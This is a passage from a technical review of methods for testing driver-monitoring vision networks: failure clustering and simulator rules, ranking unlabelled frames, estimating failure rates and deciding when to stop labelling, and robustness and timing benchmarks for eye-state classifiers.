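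A stricter check is to plant the causes of failure beforehand. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) altered test images in ways the networks could not handle, for example by blurring them, so they knew why the networks failed. They then compared 99 combinations of feature extraction and clustering on six tasks, including gaze, drowsiness and the detection of children left in cars. The best combination resembled SAFE but used UMAP to reduce the number of features. On average, 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared one planted cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. The results held even for causes behind fewer than a tenth of the failures.

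These results are better evidence than the earlier ones because nobody had to guess the causes. But blur changes the whole image in much the same way each time, so it is probably easier to group than a shadow that matters only at certain head angles. The same research group carried out all of these studies, so they are not independent replications.

### From a shared feature to a cause

Images in a cluster may share a feature that did not cause the failures. If every misread face in a cluster has blue eyes and is turned 45 degrees, the angle alone may have caused the errors. This problem is worse when the test photographs lack variety. The two head-pose networks that Fahmy and colleagues studied in 2022 were tested on photographs of a single person, so the images in every cluster shared that person's nose, skin and hair.

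Comparing failures with successes helps to identify the conditions that distinguish them. If 70% of the drivers whom the network misreads wear glasses, but so do 70% of those it reads correctly, glasses alone do not explain the errors. SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs), a program that Fahmy and colleagues built on HUDD, uses a simulator to create such comparisons. It runs three genetic searches for each of HUDD's clusters of misread photographs.

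The first search looks for renders that belong to the cluster. SEDE measures the distance from each render's relevance map to that of the cluster's most central photograph, then divides it by the distance of the farthest photograph in the cluster. A result of 1 or less means that the render is inside the cluster. Once the renders are inside, the search makes them as different from each other as possible, so that a feature such as blue eyes is less likely to appear in all of them. For each of these renders, the second search looks for a similar one that the network misreads. The third search then looks for a render that is close to each misread one but that the network reads correctly.

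SEDE gives the settings of the misread and correctly read renders to PART, an algorithm that learns if-then rules. Fahmy and colleagues give this example, in which the program applies the first rule that fits:

1. If the head is turned more than 50.34°, the network fails.
2. If it is turned less than 13.34°, the network succeeds.
3. If it is tilted more than 60° and turned more than 30°, the network fails.
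4. If it is tilted 60° or less, the network succeeds.
5. In all other cases, the network fails.

A head turned 40° and tilted 20° reaches the fourth rule, so the network should read it correctly. If the head is tilted 65° instead, the third rule predicts a failure. Rules can also include light. For example, a rule can describe a head turned more than 60° with light from an angle above 45°, which leaves both eyes barely visible and in shadow.

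To test the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new renders for each of 26 clusters, drawing the settings at random from the rules' unsafe ranges. The table compares the networks' accuracy on these renders with their accuracy on random renders.

| Network | Random renders | Renders from the unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
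| Key-points | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

The largest drop in accuracy was about 80 percentage points, from 87.0% to 6.2%. The drop was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 clusters. The rules therefore find regions where the networks perform badly. The clusters differ widely, though, and accuracy in one cluster was 79.8%, only about seven points lower than on random renders.

The passing variants help rule out harmless features, but they do not prove what caused a failure, because a misread render and its nearest correctly read neighbour may differ in head angle, light and face at once. A controlled test would change only one setting, as Ul Haq and colleagues did when they moved only the lamp. SEDE's rules also mix in features that failures and successes share. PART leaves out settings that do not separate the two, such as a head that looks up in both, but SEDE then adds the range of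 each omitted setting to describe the cluster fully. An engineer who reads only the final rule therefore cannot tell which conditions made the difference.

Fahmy and colleagues also measured the accuracy drops on renders, and did not collect new photographs that match the rules to see whether accuracy drops on those too. The rules can only include features the simulator controls, which excludes jewellery, for example. The searches are also slow, taking about 80 hours per cluster with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the more detailed one.

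### How often drivers meet the condition

A rule with measurable conditions lets engineers estimate how much a failure matters in use. Suppose drivers spend 1% of their time in a region where the network is right 6% of the time, and 20% in one where it is right 80% of the time. Per 100 frames of driving, the first region produces 0.94 errors and the second produces 4, about four times as many, even though the network is more accurate there.

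These time shares have to come from recordings of real driving. Head angles are fairly easy to measure in a car, but the position of a lamp in a simulator has no simple counterpart on the road. Risk also depends on how serious a failure is, not only on how often it happens. Attaoui and colleagues point out that bags in child seats may often confuse a seat sensor but only cause false alarms, while a misread gaze can hide that a driver is not watching the road.

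### Descriptions in words

Vision-language models could describe features for which a simulator has no setting. For example, HUDD put some faces with visible white teeth into two head-pose clusters, and only a person looking at the images could name what they shared. According to *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), these models group images by meaning effectively, and methods that use them either take a criterion that a person states in words or find one automatically. The paper looks for recurring types of failure across the logs of autonomous systems, without labelled examples, whereas earlier work in robotics mostly used language models to explain one failure at a time.

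*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses vision-language models to debug other networks and check them during use, and cites HUDD as earlier work. For a driver monitoring system, a description such as "teeth visible" would only identify a feature that the misread images share, and engineers would have to check how often it occurs in images that the network reads correctly. Vision-language models also misread cabin scenes, as Sorokin and Friedl's tests showed.

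### Retraining on the failures

Engineers can also use the clusters to improve the network. HUDD and SAFE search a pool of unlabelled images for ones that resemble the clusters. Engineers label these images, and the network trains on them together with its original training images. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters so that rare failures carry as much weight in training as common ones.

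Any additional training images might help, so a gain over the original network is only weak evidence that the clusters are useful. Fahmy and colleagues therefore compared HUDD with two baselines, each using a random sample of the pool as large as HUDD's selection. One baseline retrained the network on the whole sample, and the other only on the sampled images that the network got wrong. The table shows the better baseline, along with SAFE's results from the later study.

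| Task | Original network | Better baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| Head pose | 44.1% | 66.7% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Key-points | 45.0% | 73.8% | 75.2% | 79.2% |

Retraining on images selected by SAFE raised key-point accuracy by 34 points, while retraining on random images raised it by 29. For head pose, the gains were 25.5 points with SAFE and about 23 with random images. The image pool for these two tasks included two new face models, and the networks had originally trained on only six, so much of the gain probably came from the added faces. SAFE's advantage over HUDD for key-points may be partly due to its larger selection, 659 images against 502.

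SEDE generates new images, which the simulator labels, instead of choosing them from a pool. Fahmy and colleagues used each cluster's rules to generate 50 renders, then added these to all the original training photographs and 5% of the original renders. They compared this with adding the same number of random renders, with or without selection by HUDD. The table gives the accuracy on real photographs.

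| Network | Original network | Random renders | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-points | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

SEDE's largest gain over the original network was more than 18 percentage points, for the head-pose network with the more detailed simulator. SEDE outperformed HUDD, the better of the two alternatives in each case, by between 6 and 10 points. These results are stronger evidence for targeted images than those of the HUDD and SAFE experiments, because random renders made two of the networks worse.

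However, SEDE built its clusters from the test photographs that the original network misread and generated renders to resemble them, and Fahmy and colleagues then measured the improvement on the same test set. They also retrained each network three times and kept the version that scored best on that set. They did the same for the alternatives, so this choice should not favour SEDE much, but SEDE's renders, unlike the random ones, were aimed at the test failures. The head-pose photographs also show only one person, so part of the gain may not carry over to other drivers. Testing on new photographs, of people not used in the clustering, would show how much of the gain remains.

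An overall gain in accuracy can also hide new errors. For the key-point network, a gain of 6 percentage points on 1,000 photographs could mean that retraining corrected 60 errors and introduced none, or that it corrected 100 and introduced 40. If those 40 all involve drivers looking down at their laps, the retrained network could be more dangerous than the original. Engineers can check for this by comparing the two networks' results image by image and running the clustering again on the new failures.

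## Choosing which recordings to label and judging when there are enough

A simulator labels its own images, but people have to label recordings of real drivers, and cars record far more than anyone can label. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes recordings from only 29 cars and 122 drivers that already included 2.2 billion frames of drivers' faces. In *Semi-Automated Annotation of Discrete States in Large Video Datasets* (Fridman and Reimer, 2016), annotators spent 6,000 hours marking where drivers looked in 150 hours of video, or 16 million frames. Two people labelled each glance and a third settled disagreements. At that rate, 2.2 billion frames would take about 825,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work.

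Testers therefore have to choose which frames to label and decide when to stop. The right choice depends on whether they want to find failures or to measure how often the network fails.

### Ranking frames by uncertainty

A classifier, a network that sorts images into classes, usually returns a probability for each class. DeepGini, a score from 2020, uses these probabilities to rank unlabelled frames:

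DeepGini = 1 − (sum of the squared class probabilities)

If an eye-state network returns 0.50 for "open" and 0.50 for "closed" on one frame, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50, the maximum for two classes. If it returns 0.95 and 0.05 on another, the score is 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095. Testers label the first frame before the second. They need only the network's output probabilities to calculate the score, so they can also use it on networks from outside suppliers that provide those probabilities.

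Similar scores use the highest probability, the gap between the two highest, or the entropy, another measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. All of these rank the frames in the same order as DeepGini when there are only two classes. The order can differ when there are more, but *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) reports no significant differences between scores of this kind.

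These scores rank confident errors too low. If a shadow makes the network return 0.99 for "closed" when the eye is open, the score is only 0.02. The frame lands near the bottom of the list among the easy ones, and a tester who labels from the top never reaches it. The scores also need class probabilities, so they cannot be used with a network that returns only positions, such as IEE's key-point network.

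*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DuFP, a method that adds a second score to try to catch confident errors. DuFP compares the network's internal representation of a new image with those of training images. The ambiguity score is high if the image lies about as close to a rival class as to the class the network chose. The atypicality score is high if few training images of the chosen class lie nearby, even when no rival is close.

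### Coverage and surprise

Neuron coverage is the counterpart of tracking which branches of a program have run:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test ÷ all neurons

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold. If one frame activates 300 of 1,000 neurons and the next activates 100 others, coverage rises from 30% to 40%. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training images can be enough to reach 100% coverage. This undermines the hope that inactive neurons would point to untested behaviour and that testers could stop once coverage was high enough.

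Other coverage criteria are stricter. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's outputs during training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range. Sun and colleagues propose criteria for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. One requires the tests to show that switching a single neuron on or off can switch a neuron in the next layer.

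Surprise adequacy measures how much a frame differs from the training data. The tester records the frame's activation trace, which is the outputs of all the neurons in one layer, and compares it with the traces of the training images. The likelihood-based version (LSA) is the negative logarithm of the density of training traces around the frame's trace, so a frame scores high when few training traces are close to its own.

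The distance-based version (DSA) takes the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the class the network chose, and divides it by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. If these distances are 3 and 4, the score is 0.75, and if the first grows to 6, the score rises to 1.5. Both versions require access to the network's internals and its training images.

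### How the rankings compare

Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 22 other rankings on four image tasks and two text tasks. They used ordinary inputs, corrupted ones and adversarial ones, which somebody has altered deliberately to fool the network. Their measure, APFD, is high when a ranking puts the failures early:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions) ÷ (inputs × failures) + 1 ÷ (2 × inputs)

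If a network misreads two of ten frames and the ranking puts them first and second, the result is 1 − 3/20 + 1/20 = 0.90. The result is 0.10 if they come last, and it averages 0.50 for a random order.

DeepGini scored between 0.77 and 0.91 on ordinary inputs, but only about 0.50, no better than chance, on adversarial inputs in three of the four image tasks. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 comparisons. On pictures of house numbers, it scored 0.91 against DeepGini's 0.89 on ordinary images, and 0.66 against 0.50 on adversarial ones. Li and colleagues designed DuFP themselves, so the results need independent confirmation. Most of the other recent methods did no better on average than the simple uncertainty scores.

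*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 methods with budgets of 50 to 200 labels. The table gives averages for classification tasks, at an average budget of 125 labels. The last column is the gap between the network's accuracy on the selected inputs and its accuracy on all inputs.

| Selection method | Misread inputs among 125 | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
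|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise (DSA) | 105 | 73 |
| DeepGini | 59 | 36 |
| Random | 16 | 2 |
| Neuron coverage | 9 | 14 |

DSA did best here at finding failures, but in Li and colleagues' comparison its variants ranked inputs little better than chance. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues turned surprise into a form of coverage, which favours a spread of high and low scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues picked the most surprising inputs. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* also reports better results with raw surprise scores.

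Even so, some of the DSA results look implausibly good. One network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative misclassified 124 of the 125 reviews that DSA selected. If a score computed without labels could find errors this reliably, engineers could correct them by reversing the network's answers on the selected reviews. Other researchers should reproduce this result before anyone relies on it.

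### Whether neuron coverage tracks failures

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) review the evidence for and against neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*. In 2018, Tian and colleagues found that coverage changed with the internal state of networks for self-driving cars, and Ma and colleagues found that finer coverage criteria could detect errors caused by adversarial images. But Zenan Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural images the network misread. Dong and colleagues examined 100 networks and found that high coverage did not imply robustness. Harel-Canada and colleagues obtained fewer test inputs when they took coverage into account.

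Those critical studies mostly used small pictures of digits and objects, so Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested a network that detects people in crowds. They altered images with simple changes, such as adjusting the brightness or shifting the picture by up to two pixels, or with adversarial perturbations. They counted an altered image as a bug if the network's detection score fell to 60% or less of its original value (30% in a stricter version). In some runs, the altered image also had to raise coverage. They then added the bugs to the training images and retrained the network.

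Retraining helped with or without the coverage condition, but in five of six comparisons the average improvement was slightly larger without it. For example, the score on adversarial images of networks retrained on adversarial bugs rose by 67% without the condition and by 64% with it. These small differences may partly reflect fewer training images, since the condition can only reduce the number of bugs, but there was no sign that coverage helped. Coverage also barely changed when performance dropped sharply. The original network's detection score was 43% on ordinary images and 25% on corrupted ones, while its coverage at the lowest threshold was 65% and 64%.

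Supporters and critics of coverage were measuring different things. Supporters showed that coverage responds when an input puts the network into an unusual state, as adversarial images often do. Critics asked whether it predicts ordinary mistakes, which need not involve an unusual state. For example, an open eye that the network misclassifies as closed may activate the same neurons as a closed one. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. A ranking by neuron coverage scored 0.32 on ordinary pictures of clothing, worse than chance, but had the best score of all (0.69) on adversarial house numbers.

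The type of output also seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues tested networks that predict a steering angle, neuron coverage found 66 errors among 125 labelled images, while random selection found 38. Key-point networks also output numbers rather than classes, so coverage may be worth trying on them. However, Zhang and colleagues used only one driving dataset and variations on it for the steering tests, and they do not explain why coverage did so much better.

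Results for retraining are mixed too. In the same comparison, retraining on inputs chosen by k-multisection coverage raised classifiers' accuracy the most, by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while retraining on inputs chosen by DSA lowered it by 0.3 points. But *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that quality does not rise steadily when engineers retrain on data with higher coverage.

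Researchers are still proposing new criteria, such as NLC, which measures how much each neuron's output varies across the tests and how the outputs correlate. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that adding a test can lower the NLC score, and that the score depends on the order of the tests. A tester could hardly use such a score to decide when to stop adding tests.

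### Estimating the failure rate from few labels

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) show in *Operation is the hardest teacher* how much a test set chosen to include failures can exaggerate the failure rate. One of their networks, which reads handwritten digits, misread 95 of 10,000 images, or 0.95%. One version of their DeepEST method chose 200 images, of which the network had misread about 45. Dividing 45 by 200 would suggest a failure rate of about 22%.

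Testers can correct for this if they know how likely each frame was to be sampled. Suppose 10,000 frames consist of 1,000 hard ones and 9,000 easy ones, and a tester labels 100 of each at random. The network misreads 20 of the hard frames and one of the easy ones, a raw failure rate of 10.5%. But each labelled hard frame represents 10 frames and each labelled easy one represents 90. The estimated total is 20 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 290 failures, or 2.9% of all frames.

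The correction works only if every frame has some chance of being selected. A tester who labels only the 200 frames with the highest DeepGini scores learns nothing about the other frames, and weighting the results cannot correct for this.

DeepEST starts with a random image. It then chooses each further image in one of two ways. With a probability of 80%, it favours images that look suspicious because of low confidence or high surprise. Otherwise, it picks at random from all those left. After each label it computes:

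estimate = (failures found so far + outcome ÷ chance of selection) ÷ all images

The outcome is 1 for a misread image and 0 for a correct one, and the final failure rate is the average over all the steps. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions, but a single run can be far off. Among 10,000 images, one that raises no suspicion has a chance of about 0.2 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00002 of being picked at each step. If DeepEST picks such an image and the network has misread it, that one error adds 2.5 percentage points to an estimate from 200 labels, compared with 0.5 points in a simple random sample.

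This may explain a trade-off in the results. Guerriero and colleagues tested five combinations of networks and image sets, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions each. The version that uses confidence alone found the most failures in every case, but its mean squared error was 1.2 to 7 times that of simple random sampling. The version that combines confidence and surprise found fewer failures, and its mean squared error was 3 to 17 times smaller than random sampling's in three cases but larger in the other two.

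Zhang and colleagues report a much worse result for DeepEST, with an average estimation error of 22.7 percentage points on classification tasks, against 2.0 for random sampling. They define estimated accuracy as plain accuracy on the selected inputs, which leaves out DeepEST's reweighting. This is consistent with their figures for one digit network, where about 30% of the inputs DeepEST selected were misclassified, the true error rate was 5%, and the reported estimation error was 26 points. The result therefore shows how DeepEST performs without the correction and is little evidence of how it performs as designed.

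### When to stop

For a simple random sample, the margin of error gives a stopping rule. At about 95% confidence, it is:

margin ≈ 2 × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate) ÷ number of labels)

Suppose a car maker accepts a failure rate of up to 3%, and the network misreads 2% of the sample. With 200 labels the margin is 2 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 4% and the tester has to label more recordings. With 2,000 labels the margin is 0.6 points, which puts the upper end at 2.6%, and the tester can stop. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

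The formula is unreliable when failures are very rare. In one of Guerriero and colleagues' experiments with small samples, 18 of 30 random samples contained no failures, which would suggest perfect accuracy. When a sample contains no failures, testers need an upper bound on the failure rate instead, such as the 0.25% for 1,200 failure-free images of rendered faces.

The formula also assumes that the labelled frames are independent. Two hundred consecutive frames show about seven seconds of one driver, so they provide little more information than a single frame. Drawing frames at random from the whole archive avoids this, but the estimate still applies only to the drivers in the archive. If the archive contains 122 people, labelling more of their frames does not show how the network performs on other drivers.

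### What testers have tried on cabin video

Fridman and Reimer used uncertainty to reduce labelling on real recordings of 244 drivers. Their software used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, rather than a DNN. It looked for moments when the driver's gaze moved between six zones, such as the road and the rearview mirror, and classified the frames just before and after each move. If the highest class probability was less than ten times the second highest, people labelled the frames around the move. They also labelled the whole stretch between two moves if the classifications at its two ends differed. Otherwise, the software could give the whole stretch one label.

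At the strictest setting, people had to label a thirteenth of the material, about 460 hours of work instead of 6,000, and 99.1% of the labels were correct. At the loosest setting, the work fell to about 71 hours and accuracy to 91.2%. Even at 99.1%, about 144,000 of the 16 million labels would be wrong. That may be good enough for training, but not for measuring a network that fails on about 1% of frames. Many of the wrong labels are also confident errors, which people never check.

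HUDD and SAFE, which pick images that resemble known failures, were developed for in-car tasks too, though largely with simulated images. The evidence above for DeepGini, neuron coverage, surprise adequacy and DeepEST comes from other data, such as digits, house numbers, film reviews and road scenes. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) includes a case study at Hyundai, but it too uses road images, in which workers colour in every object by hand.

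Many high-scoring video frames can show the same event, a problem that collections of separate pictures do not have. If a driver squints for seven seconds, the 200 frames with the highest DeepGini scores may all show that squint. Testers who rank cabin video by DeepGini score would have to limit how many frames they take from each glance and each driver.

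## Measuring robustness to noise, light, new drivers and new cameras

In a production car, the faces, the lighting and sometimes the camera differ from those in the network's test recordings, so testers also measure how much its performance drops when conditions change. They do this in two ways. A corruption test takes images that the network has already processed and degrades them by a set amount, for example by adding noise or darkening them. A transfer test uses recordings made with people and cameras that were not used in training.

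A corruption test adds a disturbance to an image but leaves the face, the head angle and the correct answer unchanged, so any new errors come from the disturbance. Testers can reuse the existing labels and strengthen the disturbance step by step until the network fails. However, the test covers only disturbances that somebody has thought of and can program, so it cannot replace testing on new drivers. *Towards Robust Unsupervised Attention Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which deals with networks that predict from road video where a driver will look, uses six disturbances: two kinds of noise, motion blur, image compression, fog and snow.

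A transfer test includes the eyes of unfamiliar people, but the two sets of recordings also differ in other ways. If accuracy drops by 20 percentage points, testers cannot tell how much of the drop comes from the camera, the light or the people. Good results in corruption tests do not guarantee good transfer. Research on image classifiers, which Florez-Zela (2026) reviews in *Beyond aggregate scores*, found that robustness to artificial corruptions carries over only partly to natural changes.

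### Keeping test drivers out of the training data

Suppose a researcher films ten drivers, cuts the video into frames and sets aside a random fifth of the frames for testing. Nearly every test frame then closely matches a training frame filmed a fraction of a second earlier or later, with the same face, shirt and light. If one driver was alert in the morning recording and drowsy in the evening one, the network can score well on that driver's frames by recognising the evening light. *Cross-Source Prediction of a Visual Load Index from Vehicle Kinematic Features* describes the same problem in driving data, where a model can memorise a driver's usual eye movements and habits. Its remedy is to put all of a driver's recordings in either the training set or the test set.

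A test of robustness to new drivers must use people who don't appear in the training data. *Keep Your AI-es on the Road* (2020) used about 22,500 images of only 26 drivers. A random split gave results that "seemed too good", so the researchers held out all the images of five drivers instead. The official split of the Distracted Driver Dataset also puts the same people in the training and test sets, according to *Real-Time Driver State Monitoring Using a CNN Based Spatio-Temporal Approach* (2019). When driver identities are missing, testers can only approximate the separation. *C-DIRA* (2025) does this by grouping distraction images into clusters and holding out one cluster at a time.

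*TEMPEST* (2026) tested a model that identifies who is driving from the vehicle's signals. With the same model and recordings, accuracy was 99.9% when the data was split randomly, but only 33% when the test data came from a later period than the training data. Identifying drivers requires the same people in the training and test data, so unfamiliar drivers cannot explain the drop. The random split had hidden the model's reliance on training data recorded close in time to the test data.

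In *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained drowsiness classifiers on three drivers and tested them on a fourth, repeating this with each of the four as the test driver. The best average accuracy was 57.6%. Always answering "drowsy" would have done almost as well, since 54.6% of the frames show drowsy drivers. Another study reports 96.2% on the same dataset without separating training drivers from test drivers. Comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the split, because that study also used a large video network, while Ajayi and colleagues used four numbers describing how far the eyes were open.

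### Six networks and a change of camera

Florez-Zela's benchmark applies both kinds of test to one task in driver monitoring, deciding whether the eyes are open or closed. It compares six compact networks with between 1.3 and 11.4 million parameters. Florez-Zela used MRL Eye, a collection of near-infrared close-ups of single eyes, with images of 26 people for training, 6 others for choosing the best version of each network, and 5 more for testing. The transfer test used RT-BENE, which has 107,350 colour frames of 14 people in natural surroundings. Each network judged both eyes, and the average of the two probabilities decided the answer.

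Plain accuracy is misleading on RT-BENE because the eyes are open in 102,793 of the frames. A program that always answered "open" would be right about 96% of the time and would never notice a closed eye. Florez-Zela therefore uses macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight. For each class, precision is the share of the network's answers of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class that the network finds. The two combine into one number:

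F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for open eyes and the F1 for closed ones. The program that always answers "open" has an F1 of 0.98 for open eyes and 0 for closed ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.49. These are the results for the six networks:

| Network | Macro-F1, MRL Eye | Macro-F1, RT-BENE | Accuracy, RT-BENE | Blinks read as open | Open eyes read as blinks |
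|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.975 | 0.777 | 94.6% | 10.2% | 5.2% |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 0.963 | 0.639 | 87.0% | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 0.978 | 0.631 | 87.9% | 29.7% | 11.4% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.979 | 0.603 | 82.2% | 6.2% | 18.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.963 | 0.555 | 77.1% | 12.6% | 23.3% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.957 | 0.207 | 22.2% | 1.1% | 81.2% |

On MRL Eye, the networks score between 0.957 and 0.979, too close to suggest which will cope with a new camera. On RT-BENE, they score between 0.207 and 0.777. All six are less accurate than the program that always answers "open", even DeiT-Tiny, which finds 90% of the blinks. DeiT-Tiny mislabels only 5.2% of the open frames as blinks, but there are so many open frames that 57% of its "blink" answers are wrong.

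Part of the drop in macro-F1 comes from this imbalance rather than worse recognition. In the MRL Eye test, 86% of the images show closed eyes, while only 4% of the RT-BENE frames show a blink. If DeiT-Tiny had made errors at the same rates on both, its macro-F1 would still have fallen from 0.975 to about 0.90. The error rates in the last two columns do not depend on the mix of classes, so they show more clearly what changed. The labels also differ, since a frame in the middle of a blink may show an only partly closed eye.

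For some networks, colour explains much of the rest of the drop. MRL Eye contains only grey near-infrared images, so Florez-Zela repeated the transfer test with the colour removed from RT-BENE, using 11 of the 14 people. MobileNetV3-Large rose from 0.547 to 0.776 and ShuffleNetV2 from 0.232 to 0.670, while DeiT-Tiny barely changed (0.744 to 0.759). Florez-Zela notes that grey versions of colour photographs are still not near-infrared images. Even so, the result suggests that a car maker whose camera records only near-infrared images should not choose a network by its score on colour pictures.

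Training on the new images did not help every network. Florez-Zela trained new versions on RT-BENE and tested each on people who were not in its training data. ShuffleNetV2 improved most. Its score rose from 0.232 to 0.713 because it misread 7% of open eyes instead of 77%, but the share of blinks it missed also rose, from 1.6% to 12.3%. In a drowsiness monitor, that would mean fewer false alarms but more missed eye closures. DeiT-Tiny's score fell slightly, possibly by chance.

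### Noise, darkness and blur

The corruption test has 21 conditions. Three change the brightness to 50%, 70% and 150% of the original, and three add horizontal motion blur. The other 15 add Gaussian noise, which randomly changes every pixel, at three strengths with five random patterns each. At the mildest strength, about two thirds of the pixels change by no more than 4% of the brightness range.

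On MRL Eye, every network scored at least 0.85 under every brightness and blur condition. Noise lowered scores far more. Even at the mildest strength, MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 classified every image as closed, which gave them a score of 0.46. Their accuracy would still have been 86%, because 86% of the eyes in the test were closed. At medium strength, EfficientFormer-L1 instead classified every eye as open. DeiT-Tiny's score fell gradually, from 0.969 to 0.916 and then to 0.809.

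The training images included random changes in brightness and contrast but no added noise, which may explain why most networks coped with changes in light but not with noise. DeiT-Tiny had the same training but did not follow this pattern, so network design matters as well. A manufacturer could add noise to the training images and test again.

These results also show that a corruption test is a poor predictor of transfer. MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 failed identically under mild noise, but on RT-BENE one scored 0.603 and the other 0.207.

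### Timing on a small computer

A network must also run fast enough on the car's hardware to keep up with the camera. Florez-Zela timed the six networks on a Jetson Nano, a small, low-power Nvidia computer. The limit for processing a pair of eyes was 33.3 milliseconds, the interval between frames at 30 frames per second. It applied to the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of the runs finished, because an average can be low despite occasional long delays.

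Only ShuffleNetV2 (12.7 milliseconds) and MobileNetV3-Large (23.6) met the limit, while the others took between 46.9 and 64.1. Speed on a larger machine was a poor guide, as DeiT-Tiny was the fastest of the six on a laptop's graphics processor but fifth on the Jetson. These times cover only the network. If the other steps run in sequence with it, MobileNetV3-Large leaves less than 10 milliseconds for capturing the image, finding the eyes and deciding whether to warn.

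Skipping frames is a poor solution because blinks are short. In *Blinking Beyond EAR*, blink detection accuracy was 95% at 30 frames per second but 51% at 10. The frame rate can also change with a new camera. One drowsiness classifier's accuracy fell from 98% at 30 frames per second to 69% when its training videos mixed several frame rates. The classifier was trained on very few videos, so its accuracy figures are rough.

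### Requirements and weighted totals

Florez-Zela's second requirement for errors was that the networks trained on RT-BENE recognise at least half of the blinks and at least half of the open eyes in each of the 21 corrupted conditions, without their answers collapsing into a single class. The table shows the results for both requirements, and its last column gives the lower of the two recognition rates in the worst condition.

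| Network | Time per pair of eyes | Lowest recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 12.7 ms | 0% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 23.6 ms | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46.9 ms | 16% |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 50.9 ms | 1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 52.7 ms | 31% |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 64.1 ms | 0% |

No network recognised at least half of the examples in each class throughout testing, so none passed both requirements. Florez-Zela had set the limits in advance and listed no network as acceptable.

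Florez-Zela also examined an older score for four of the networks, a weighted sum of accuracy, explainability, efficiency and robustness, each rated from 0 to 1. In the version meant to favour safety, accuracy and robustness each have a weight of 0.30, and the other two each have 0.20. Moving from the worst to the best efficiency rating therefore adds 0.20 points, enough to offset a robustness rating that is 0.67 lower. ShuffleNetV2 came first in this version and in 75% of all the weightings that Florez-Zela tried, although it failed the error requirement completely.

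Totals remain useful for choosing between networks that are all acceptable. Pass-or-fail limits also have a weakness, since a network that takes 33.4 milliseconds fails and one that takes 33.3 passes, although no driver could notice the difference. Each limit therefore needs a reason. The frame rate justifies the time limit, but nothing comparable justifies the 50% limit for errors. A monitor that missed half of all closures would hardly be acceptable in a car, and Florez-Zela describes the 50% limit as a tool for comparison, not a safety standard.

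The rule against collapse is also flawed, because a perfect network would break it. The rule counts a collapse when at least 95% of a network's answers belong to one class, and the eyes are open in 96% of the frames used. The flaw did not affect the outcome, because all six networks failed on recognition rates anyway. For every network, the worst condition involved noise, so the verdict depends heavily on whether a real cabin camera produces noise that strong.

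Five test drivers are too few for precise scores. For EfficientFormer-L1 in one brightness condition, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.96. Florez-Zela trained each network from one random starting point, used only two datasets, and did not test reflections, covered eyes or several corruptions at once. The study is good evidence that the networks' rankings change from one test to the next, but weak evidence about which of the six is best.

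### Several disturbances at once

At night on a rough road, an image may be dark, noisy and blurred. Testing these effects separately can underestimate their combined effect. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, tested a network that recognises traffic signs. It withstood shifts of the image in 94.7% of cases and changes of scale in 93.0%. If the two effects were independent, it would have withstood both together in 88.1% of cases (0.947 × 0.930), but it did so in 85.5%.

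Testing all combinations of disturbances soon takes a lot of computation. Three disturbances at six levels each, including zero, require 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 tests, and a fourth raises the number to 1,296. Each test runs the network on a whole set of images. If the order matters, as it can when blur smooths away noise added before it, three disturbances require 916 tests.

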